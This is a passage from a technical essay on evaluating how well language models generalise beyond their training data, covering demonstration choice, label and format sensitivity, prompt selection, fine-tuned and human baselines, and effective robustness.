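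An evaluator can also keep the test the same and vary the training cutoff, using a family of models with a series of cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several such families. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for every year from 1999 to 2024. If accuracy jumps between two neighbouring versions, the text dated between their cutoffs is a good place to look for the cause.

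### From small models to large ones

Successes in these experiments are easier to generalize to large models than failures. One clear example is enough to establish that a transformer can solve tasks outside the support of its training distribution, and Goddard and colleagues provided one. The failures on sums of lines and waves show only what a model with 9.5 million parameters did after a particular kind of training. In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, larger transformers usually coped better with shifted prompts, sometimes even when they were hardly better on ordinary ones.

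The 120° threshold doesn't carry over to pretrained language models. Goddard and colleagues point out that linear functions have a natural measure of similarity, but it is unclear how to measure similarity for more general problems. Without such a measure, nobody can say how wide a cap a web corpus covers or how far translation is from arithmetic.

The small transformers also had an advantage over language models: every sequence they trained on was a few-shot prompt in exactly the format of the test, so they were trained directly to learn from demonstrations. A language model trains on ordinary documents, in which a series of questions and answers is only one of many patterns. The function experiments are therefore closer to task-specific training than to text prediction, even though each test involves a new function.

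Historical models train on real text, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that over a trillion tokens of old text would eventually be enough for a GPT-3.5-level model. By comparison, Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. In September 2026, Underwood and colleagues were still testing the 13-billion-parameter talkie. If talkie can't write a longer program, this may be because it has never seen code, or because models of its ability can't learn that much from a prompt. Comparing talkie with its twin can't show which explanation is right, because the twin has seen code and doesn't need to learn it from the demonstrations.

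Post-training widens the gap further. Levine and colleagues built talkie's instruction data from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it. They acknowledge that this gives the chat version some modern habits. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by limiting each answer to words from the historical source and a short list of function words. Neither method offers an obvious way to give a historical model the long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that current models go through, because the problems would bring in the modern material the cutoff was meant to exclude.

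## Writing the prompt and choosing the demonstrations

Few evaluators can train their own model to control what it has seen, but all of them control the prompt. If the prompt contains demonstrations, the test items can differ in distribution from the demonstrations as well as from the pretraining data. An evaluation may contain either shift, both or neither.

| | Demonstrations like the test items | Demonstrations unlike the test items |
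|---|---|---|
| Test items like the pretraining data | Film reviews, tested on other film reviews | Film reviews, tested on tweets |
| Test items unlike the pretraining data | Ten of the wind-farm operator's notes, tested on its other notes | Posts from a public car-repair forum, tested on the operator's notes |

The bottom row assumes that the notes really are unlike anything on the web.

The two shifts are easy to confuse. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) calls the pretrain–test shift "inherently difficult" to quantify and uses wrongly labelled demonstrations as a stand-in, on the grounds that the model should assign low probability to text that contradicts its training data. This measures how well the model performs despite errors in its prompt, but the test items are science questions that may still fall entirely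 within the pretraining distribution.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, used ambiguous demonstrations to study the second shift. The model had to turn statements into questions, for example changing "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" to "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" All eight demonstrations fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the first rule gives a correct question for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks."

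Eight of the ten models did well on new sentences like those in the demonstrations. Their scores varied widely on sentences where the two rules give different answers, and model size didn't explain the variation. Because these eight models had shown they understood the task and the answer format, their failures are good evidence that they inferred the wrong rule from the prompt.

### Where the demonstrations come from

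A zero-shot prompt avoids the second shift, but the model may misread the task. Demonstrations from the same source as the test make this less likely, but the score then measures how well the model does on unfamiliar material after seeing a few labelled examples of it. Demonstrations from another source show the model the task without revealing the test domain, so they suit claims about generalising to a new domain better.

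An evaluator can measure how much the second shift hurts performance by running both kinds of demonstration on the same test items. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), mostly by researchers at Google, includes an early example of this comparison, using four OpenAI models. The test items came from SST-2, the set of film-review sentences, and the demonstrations came from either SST-2 or another set, Rotten Tomatoes. The labels were "foo" and "bar", so the model had to learn from the demonstrations which label meant favourable.

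| Demonstrations from | text-ada-001 (smallest) | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

The researchers concluded that robustness to OOD data emerges with scale. With only 100 test items, the small drops of the two larger models could be due to chance. The shift was also slight, because SST-2's sentences come from the same collection of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The result shows that the small models were fragile, but it is weak evidence of how the larger ones would perform on tweets.

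Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried a much larger shift by replacing the text of the demonstrations with random sentences from an unrelated corpus. Most of the models they tested scored 3 to 16 points lower. In one multiple-choice condition, GPT-J did worse than with no demonstrations. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, made subtler changes, altering the inputs of the demonstrations but keeping each one a correct example of the task. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

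Demonstrations from another source can also help. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 models examples of formal deduction before puzzles about logical order, choosing ones that shared words with each puzzle. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 9.3 points higher than it did zero-shot, but the 4-billion-parameter model scored 19.3 points lower. The gain doesn't show that these demonstrations worked as well as solved puzzles of the same kind would have.

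### What the labels contribute

Min and colleagues tested what happens when demonstrations have random labels. They used six models, with two scoring methods each, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and the models kept most of their advantage over zero-shot prompting. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. When they used random English words as labels, performance fell by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method.

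The Google researchers reversed the labels instead, labelling every favourable review in the prompt as negative. They still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations should score below 50%. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 over several tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models hardly changed. No GPT-3 model, including the largest, fell clearly below chance. Min and colleagues had tested nothing larger than GPT-3, so the Google researchers saw no contradiction with their results and attributed the difference to scale.

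Random and reversed labels also give the model different evidence about the task. With 16 random labels, about eight fit the ordinary rule and eight fit the reversed one. In the latent-task account, this evidence roughly cancels out, and the model falls back on the rule that was more common in training. With 16 reversed labels, all 16 fit the reversed rule. A small loss from random labels therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores labels in general, because the same model could still follow reversed ones.

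An evaluator can separate prior knowledge from learning in the prompt by replacing labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, learned unrelated labels like these better than PaLM did, but it was worse at following reversed labels. When the demonstrations reversed the labels, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. These models are from 2022 or earlier, so the sizes at which the two abilities appeared are of historical interest, but the method still works.

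### Demonstrations that are too close

Random labels lower performance more when the demonstrations resemble the test item. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the test item worked well with correct labels, but random labels lowered performance significantly on almost all datasets. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) attribute this to a copying effect, in which the model tends to repeat the label of a demonstration very similar to the test item.

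In one example, the test item is a statement that a player may be really cool but isn't worth the price. A demonstration that calls the player "not worth any price" is wrongly labeled "great", and the model also outputs "great" for the test item.

To measure copying, Lyu and colleagues put the test item itself among the demonstrations. When it was labeled correctly there, GPT-J gave the same label 90.8% of the time, but this is weak evidence of copying because that label was also the right answer. When the item was labeled incorrectly, GPT-J repeated the wrong label 73.9% of the time. With ordinary demonstrations, it classified about 84% of these customer reviews correctly, so without copying we would expect it to give the wrong label only about 16% of the time.

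Evaluators who automatically pick the demonstrations most similar to each test item can create train–test overlap inside the prompt, even if the pretraining data contain nothing like the test. To check whether the model is copying the label of the closest demonstration, they can change that label and see how often the answer changes with it. They can also report accuracy separately for test items with and without a close match.

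*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying in four open models fine-tuned on prompts that contained demonstrations. Training with only similar demonstrations made the models somewhat more prone to copy from demonstrations whether or not they were relevant, while training with random ones taught them to make little use of a closely related example. Training with a mixture avoided both problems. The copying test used mismatched labels as a deliberate stress test, so its scores don't show how often models copy in normal use. The results also don't show how a model behaves without such training, but they suggest that copying may depend on a model's post-training.

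### Format, order and scoring

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested changes only to spacing, punctuation, capital letters and the numbering of options. For example, "Passage: … || Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE … ANSWER …" on separate lines. The demonstrations and their order stayed the same. The paper defined the spread as the best format's accuracy minus the worst's. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats each, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest reported spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B.

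Changing the format also sometimes changed which model scored higher. When Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, switching to another format reversed the lead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using the same prompt for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range over several formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar results for paraphrased instructions, including a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

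*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed the same problem in larger and newer models. Su and colleagues tried 30 characters for separating the demonstrations and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst characters was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 29 for Gemma 2 9B and 46 for GPT-4o, which scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". They could make any of the open models they compared rank first by choosing the right character.

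The spread exaggerates how much a typical choice matters. GPT-4o averaged 69% over all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Trying more prompts can also only widen the spread, so it means little unless the evaluator reports how many prompts were tried.

The order of the demonstrations also matters. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders, and Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which order alone changed accuracy a lot and the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another. The effect of order was much smaller with hundreds of demonstrations. Min and colleagues found little benefit from using more than eight, so extra demonstrations may steady a score more than they raise it. An evaluator can also draw new demonstrations for each test item, as the Google researchers did, so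 that the result doesn't depend on a single selection or order.

The scoring method can explain much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompts each. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a typo for 1.7.) Rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

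A model's average score can stay stable across prompts while its results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked a sample of questions and reached the same verdict under all 12 prompts for 86% of those from ARC-Challenge, but only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. An evaluator who wants to know which questions a model can solve needs more than one prompt, even if the overall score barely changes.

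*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) separates the two problems by measuring how a change of format affects both accuracy and the share of answers that the scoring program can read. If both fall, the evaluator should read some of the rejected answers before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

### Room for written reasoning

Demonstrations can also include reasoning before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Mueller and colleagues tested this with demonstrations from MNLI and test items from HANS, the test of shortcuts in judging entailment. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 92% of the entailment pairs and 81% of the non-entailment pairs right. With demonstrations that included a step-by-step analysis of the grammar, it got 97% and 59% right, so it relied more on the shortcuts. Most of the other models also did worse on the non-entailment pairs.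 In the question task, reasoning tended to raise accuracy on familiar sentence types but not on unfamiliar ones.

Many newer models reason without demonstrations, so demonstrations can handicap them. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. For strict scoring, they looked for the number after the special marker used in GSM8K's own solutions. For lenient scoring, they asked the model to state its final answer as a number.

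| Prompt and scoring | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| One demonstration, strict scoring | 60.8% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| One demonstration, lenient scoring | 72.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| Eight demonstrations, lenient scoring | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |

Qwen's 3.0% is almost entirely due to format, but Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost over ten points even with lenient scoring. Mathstral scored 83.3% when it had written the eight worked solutions itself, so the style of GSM8K's solutions, rather than the presence of demonstrations, seems to have caused the drop. Llama 3.1, the least specialised of the three, did better with demonstrations than with the problem alone.

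Pushkin and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting is no longer a reliable way to evaluate models specialised in reasoning. Their evidence is strongest for Mathstral. They write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with human-written demonstrations, but their results include a score of 87.6% with such demonstrations, only a point below its score with no demonstrations.

Other recent studies also found that demonstrations can lower accuracy. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy on GPQA Diamond with every increase in the number of demonstrations. Demonstrations that gave answers without reasoning did the most harm. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests problems with altered real-world rules, reasoning models scored 100% zero-shot and other models about 90%, and adding demonstrations lowered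 the scores.

There is less evidence on how an instruction's wording affects reasoning models. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports a check on three of them in which a more explicit prompt made no significant difference to how well they followed instructions about how to reason. The check did not measure whether their answers were correct.

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes base models' reasoning scores as "particularly sensitive" to the quality and length of demonstrations. Longer worked solutions generally raised accuracy on MATH-500. Yandex found that demonstrations could limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, so for those it used zero-shot prompts and many attempts per problem.

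Including demonstrations in the prompt can change which model looks better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 80.7% on MATH-500 with demonstrations, but its scores stayed close to zero in the zero-shot tests, and Yandex left it out of that comparison. Yandex's own model had gone through a 280-billion-token training stage devoted to reasoning and agent tasks. A zero-shot comparison of base models may therefore partly measure how much each developer prepared its model to answer questions without demonstrations.

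### Which prompt to report

Suppose an evaluator tests one model with six reasonable prompts on film reviews and on tweets, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Film reviews | Tweets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 88% | 5 |
| B | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| C | 90% | 78% | 12 |
| D | 91% | 84% | 7 |
| E | 88% | 69% | 19 |
| F | 86% | 71% | 15 |
| Mean | 90% | 80% | 10 |

Accuracy falls by 3 points on tweets (from 93% to 90%) if the evaluator compares the best scores in each column, by 10 points if they compare the means, and by 17 if they compare the worst scores. An evaluator who reported only the best scores could call the model robust. All three figures are correct, but they suit different uses. The best score shows what the model can do when someone has found the right wording, the mean shows what a user with an ordinary prompt can expect, and the worst score matters to someone who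 can't control how people phrase their requests.

If the six prompts are a random sample of reasonable ones, the 95% interval for the average drop is about 3 to 17 points. Testing more tweets wouldn't narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the prompts.

The evaluator might also pick prompt B because it does best on tweets, but this creates two problems. The first is that the best score is partly luck. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tries each on a different sample of 100 tweets, the best will score about 87% on average. Testing the chosen prompt on new tweets removes this overestimate.

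Testing on new tweets doesn't fix the second problem, which is that the evaluator has used labelled tweets to adapt the system to tweets. The test was supposed to measure performance without that adaptation. An evaluator who reads the model's mistakes and adds "Hashtags are often sarcastic" to the prompt has given the model knowledge about the test domain without changing its weights. The resulting score can support a claim about a prompt tuned for tweets, but not a claim about generalising from reviews to tweets.

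The evaluator can keep the test valid by choosing the prompt on film reviews alone and then running it once on the tweets. In the table, this selects prompt A, which gives a drop of 5 points. Mueller and colleagues did this, choosing prompt formats by their accuracy on 100 examples of the same kind as the demonstrations. The method can still select a prompt that generalises badly, as their results with written reasoning show, but the test then measures that failure too.

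## Choosing what to compare the score with

Suppose an evaluator chooses a prompt using product reviews, runs it once on tweets, and finds that the model labels the sentiment of 72% of the tweets correctly. This score alone doesn't show how well the model generalises. If people agree about the sentiment of only three tweets in four, 72% is close to the highest score any model could get. But if a program that counts favourable words gets 70%, then 72% is unimpressive.

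*aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing models' safety and security, combines its results on unfamiliar text into a single "OOD Robustness Score". One of its tests rewrites film-review sentences from SST-2, for example by changing "do" to "doth", and treats the rewritten sentences as outside the models' training distribution. But the web contains many old plays and Bibles, so "doth" may already be familiar to the models. A low score could also mean that the rewriting obscured the sentiment, or that the model is bad at classifying film reviews in any style. A high score on the original sentences would at least rule out the last explanation.

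| Compared with | What the comparison can show | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on a supposedly familiar test | How far the score drops | One test may be harder than the other |
| A fine-tuned model on the same test | Whether training on the task would help | Different model sizes or amounts of data |
| Other prompted models on the same test | Whether this model does better than they do | Different training data |
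| People on the same test | How hard or ambiguous the items are | Models and people may find different things hard |

### BOSS and its two baselines

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets that provides the first two of these comparisons. It covers five tasks, each with one in-distribution (ID) dataset and three OOD datasets.

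For sentiment, they started with seven candidate datasets and chose Amazon reviews as the ID dataset because it is large and covers 29 kinds of product. They then looked for OOD datasets that came from other sources, had different average embeddings, and caused a large drop in accuracy for T5-large, a fairly small pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews. They picked SST (sentences from film reviews), SemEval (tweets), and DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model. T5-large scored 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on SemEval, and 47.4% on DynaSent.

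The rejected candidates show that a dataset's distance from the Amazon reviews is not the same as its difficulty. By average embedding, DynaSent was more similar to the Amazon reviews than Yelp's reviews were (57 out of 100 compared with 49), yet T5-large scored 89.3% on Yelp and only 47.4% on DynaSent. Much of the drop on DynaSent must therefore come from how hard its sentences are.

Yuan and colleagues compared small models fine-tuned on each ID dataset with several prompted models. This table shows their results for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with demonstrations from the ID dataset. The OOD columns are averages over three datasets. The last two tasks use F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false answers.

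| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Prompted, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | Prompted, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Answering from a passage | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models won on all five ID datasets, while text-davinci-003 won on nine of the 15 OOD datasets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are the better choice for ID data and prompted large models for OOD data. Finding names is an exception, because the fine-tuned model also won on all three OOD datasets.

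The comparison is also biased against the fine-tuned models, because a dataset was more likely to enter BOSS if a fine-tuned model did badly on it, and the same kind of model then served as the baseline. If Yuan and colleagues had instead looked for datasets on which text-davinci-003 failed, the prompted model would have looked worse.

### What "in-distribution" means for a prompted model

For a T5-large fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, "in-distribution" clearly means data like those reviews. When text-davinci-003 is tested zero-shot, without being fine-tuned on the reviews for the test, the label still refers to T5-large's training data.

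When the demonstrations come from Amazon, "in-distribution" can at least mean "like the demonstrations". Yuan and colleagues tested whether this similarity mattered by taking demonstrations from the OOD datasets' own training data, where those existed and fitted into the prompt. If mismatched demonstrations had caused the low OOD scores, matching ones should have raised them. Instead, text-davinci-003 scored slightly lower on seven of ten datasets, though it improved a little on both question-answering datasets. Its drop from 84.6% on Amazon to an average of 73.7% on the other sentiment datasets therefore needs another explanation, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether those datasets are harder or less familiar.

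Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which datasets are OOD for large language models, since these models may have trained on the public test sets. The only shift they consider confirmed is one in time, which would require test data from after the training cutoff. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) cites the BOSS study to support the claim that performance drops on OOD data because of shifts in the inputs or in their relation to the labels. The BOSS results support this claim only for the fine-tuned models in the study, not the prompted ones.

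### Matching the models and the examples

BOSS compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones. Other studies had done the same, often comparing GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) asked whether the fine-tuned models generalised poorly because of fine-tuning or because they were too small.

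They used seven sizes of OPT, an open model family from Meta, and gave both methods the same number of labelled sentence pairs, usually 16. The pairs came from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset. One method put the pairs in the prompt, and the other trained the model on them for 40 passes. The researchers then tested both versions of the model on the word-overlap part of HANS. Both started from the same weights, so differences in pretraining can't explain the result.

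| Model size | Lead of fine-tuning on HANS, RTE examples | Lead of fine-tuning on HANS, MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 points | 1 point |
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

So fine-tuning generalised about as well as prompting, or better, when the models were the same size. This is consistent with the fine-tuned BERT's failure on HANS, because the smallest OPT models failed too. With more training examples, the smallest models became more accurate only on familiar data, while the larger ones also improved on HANS.

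The figures in the table come from the checkpoints that did best on familiar data. For their main charts, Mosbach and colleagues instead picked the checkpoints that did best on HANS, and some smaller models then appeared to generalise well. Fifty labelled HANS examples were enough to find a good checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint this way has the same problem as choosing a prompt by its score on tweets.

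*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical work, suggests that a fine-tuned baseline can also help gauge how much a prompted model loses by not making full use of its prompt. If all the examples fit into the prompt, the prompt contains everything the model could learn from them through fine-tuning. Under the theory's assumptions, any advantage of the fine-tuned model is then a lower bound on this loss. The theory measures the loss in units of information, so it can't be applied directly to the 12-point lead. But it does suggest that the prompted 6.7-billion-parameter model got less out of its 16 examples than it could have.

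In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with invented languages, for which they could control the shift. They generated strings of digits from a small grammar and gave some of them to 18 open models, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with one edit that broke the grammar. Comparing strings within each model avoids comparing raw probabilities across models, which differ for many unrelated reasons.

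Fine-tuning usually won on the original grammar. When the researchers changed between one and five of its rules, the two methods performed about equally. Both did well on the language closest to the original and failed on the more distant ones.

On MNLI, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning won on both familiar and unfamiliar genres. They suspect contamination, because Qwen2.5 7B did much better than the other models on a dataset that had been public since 2018. This is weak evidence, as a better model would also score higher. They also suggest that genre may not meaningfully separate ID from OOD data, which is more plausible because inferring one sentence from another may require much the same skill in a novel as in a government report.

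### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

Sixteen sentence pairs mostly show a model which task to do. The comparison can come out differently when the examples contain facts the model doesn't know. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and facts that they or earlier researchers had made up. They fine-tuned the model on the facts or put the same facts in the prompt, then asked about their implications.

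One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model learned descriptions that followed a name and then had to choose the right name for a description. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

With four names to choose from, random guessing would score 25%, so missing knowledge alone can't explain a score near zero. The fine-tuning data also contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model always chose one of those names. It had apparently learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence.

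Lampinen and colleagues also tested the same model without the new facts, a baseline that evaluators often leave out. It scored close to chance on the celebrities and on two simpler datasets, so the answers were neither known nor easy to guess.

The advantage of prompting varied a lot, and was smaller for reversed comparisons between invented things, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. In a larger set of facts about 110 categories with nonsense names, prompting was again better on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts, but it hardly helped when the documents contained only one fact about a category. Fine-tuning alone also did better than chance on reversals in this set, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts.

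Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its prompt and added those conclusions to the training data. In many cases, fine-tuning on this expanded data beat prompting. The original facts already contained the necessary information, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't make it usable.

The study used one model, and the nonsense words in the prompts may have made them harder for the model to use. In a preliminary test, replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense lowered the scores from prompting, so prompting's advantage may be larger with realistic names.

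Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) ran a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They used reinforcement learning to teach a fine-tuned model to write out relevant facts from memory before answering. On conclusions that combine two facts, it then did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. What it learned carried over to a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning hadn't covered, whereas adding conclusions to the training data for the first set didn't help with the second. On pure reversals, where the only way to answer is to reverse a learned fact, it still did much worse than the model with the facts in its prompt.

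*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) offers a possible reason for the gap. When the researchers moved a fine-tuned model's internal representation of a new fact to a different place in the network, the model immediately got better at reasoning with it. This suggests fine-tuning had stored the fact where the parts of the network that do the reasoning couldn't use it.

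Fine-tuning on a skill can be just as narrow. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on arithmetic with altered rules did well on its training data but largely failed on new data. A fine-tuned baseline's score depends on how closely its training data match the test, so a prompted model may beat a narrowly trained baseline without generalising well.

### Other models and people

Comparing several prompted models on the same items removes differences in test difficulty, but not differences in training. Even talkie and its web-trained twin differ in the quality of their training texts as well as the dates.

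The ranking also depends on the mix of items. Suppose a test has 60 news tweets and 40 jokes. Model A labels 90% of the news tweets and 50% of the jokes correctly, while model B labels 75% and 70% correctly. A scores higher overall, 74% to 73%. With 40 news tweets and 60 jokes, and the same accuracy on each type, B scores higher, 72% to 66%.

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that models tended to succeed and fail on the same groups of questions in major benchmarks. Giving the questions different weights changed performance by as much as 10% and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14. An evaluator who claims that one model generalises better than another should therefore say which mix of cases the test is supposed to represent.

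Testing people on the same items can show how much of a drop in the model's score comes from the items themselves. Suppose people label 95% of the product reviews correctly and 87% of the tweets, while the model gets 80% and 72%. Both drop by 8 points, so there is no sign that the model has special trouble with tweets. People's error rate grows by a larger factor, from 5% to 13% (2.6 times), than the model's, from 20% to 28% (1.4 times). Neither comparison gives a reason to blame the model's training data for the drop.

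### Effective robustness

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. A high OOD score may therefore just mean that a model is good at the task in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) deals with this by comparing each model's OOD accuracy with the accuracy that its ID score would predict. The difference is the model's effective robustness:

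effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

To get the prediction, the evaluator tests many other models on both datasets and fits a line through the results. Suppose the line for product reviews and tweets is

predicted accuracy on tweets = 0.9 × accuracy on reviews − 5

A model that scores 80% on reviews should then score 0.9 × 80 − 5 = 67% on tweets. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 5 points. A second model that scores 90% on reviews and 76% on tweets has an effective robustness of zero, although it labels more tweets correctly than the first.

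Whether 5 points is a lot depends on how closely the other models follow the line. If they are typically 4 points above or below it, an excess of 5 is not unusual. With 1,000 tweets, the 72% also has a margin of error of almost 3 points.

Researchers usually fit the line after converting each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the relation is often straighter on that scale. The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Suppose the line fitted to the logits is "logit on tweets = logit on reviews − 0.7". At 80% on reviews, it predicts 66.5% on tweets, almost the same as before. At 95%, it predicts 90.4%, whereas the line in percentages predicts 80.5%. A model that scores 95% on reviews and 85% on tweets would therefore be 5.4 points below the logit line's prediction but 4.5 points above the percentage line's.

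OOD accuracy may also not rise in a straight line with ID accuracy. In BOSS, the fine-tuned models followed such a line fairly well for sentiment and for finding names. For natural language inference, accuracy on some OOD datasets first fell and then rose as ID accuracy improved. On AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments altered to fool a classifier, models that did better on ordinary comments did worse. In these cases, a score above a fitted straight line would mean little.

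### What different training data do to the measure

Effective robustness relies on the ID test being equally close to every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where this doesn't hold. It compares image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned images. The OOD test is ImageNet-V2, a newer version of ImageNet's test set.

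Models trained on YFCC appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, and models trained on ImageNet appeared more robust when the ID test was made from YFCC. An unfamiliar ID test lowers a model's ID score, which lowers the OOD score predicted from it, so the model's actual OOD score looks better by comparison.

The same thing can happen in the example with reviews and tweets. Suppose the line comes from models fine-tuned on product reviews, while the model under test is only prompted. If training it on product reviews raised its score on them from 80% to 88%, the prediction for tweets would rise from 67% to 74.2%. If the model still scored 72% on tweets, its effective robustness would fall from 5 points to −2.2. This may explain part of the prompted models' apparent advantage in BOSS, since their ID scores were lower partly because nobody had fine-tuned them on the ID datasets.

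Shi and colleagues solve the problem by using an ID test for each training distribution. With two tests, the line becomes a plane:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ logit(accuracy on ID test 1) + w₂ logit(accuracy on ID test 2) + b

Models trained on LAION, another set of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only ID test, and zero when both ID tests were used. The plane also predicted OOD accuracy far better than the line in some cases. On ImageNet-R, one of the OOD tests, the plane explained 98% of the variation, compared with 22% for the line.

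An evaluator of a prompted language model usually can't use this solution because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it requires knowing the training distributions of all the models. Even with an open corpus, it isn't obvious which test would represent trillions of tokens of web text. Shi and colleagues also note that a test may be less OOD for a model trained on large-scale data than for a standard classifier. In the 2020 study that defined the measure, the clearest positive outliers among the more accurate models had been trained on much more data, though not all such models stood out. A positive excess can mean that a model handles unfamiliar data better, or that the test data were closer to its training data.

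### Whether one OOD test predicts another

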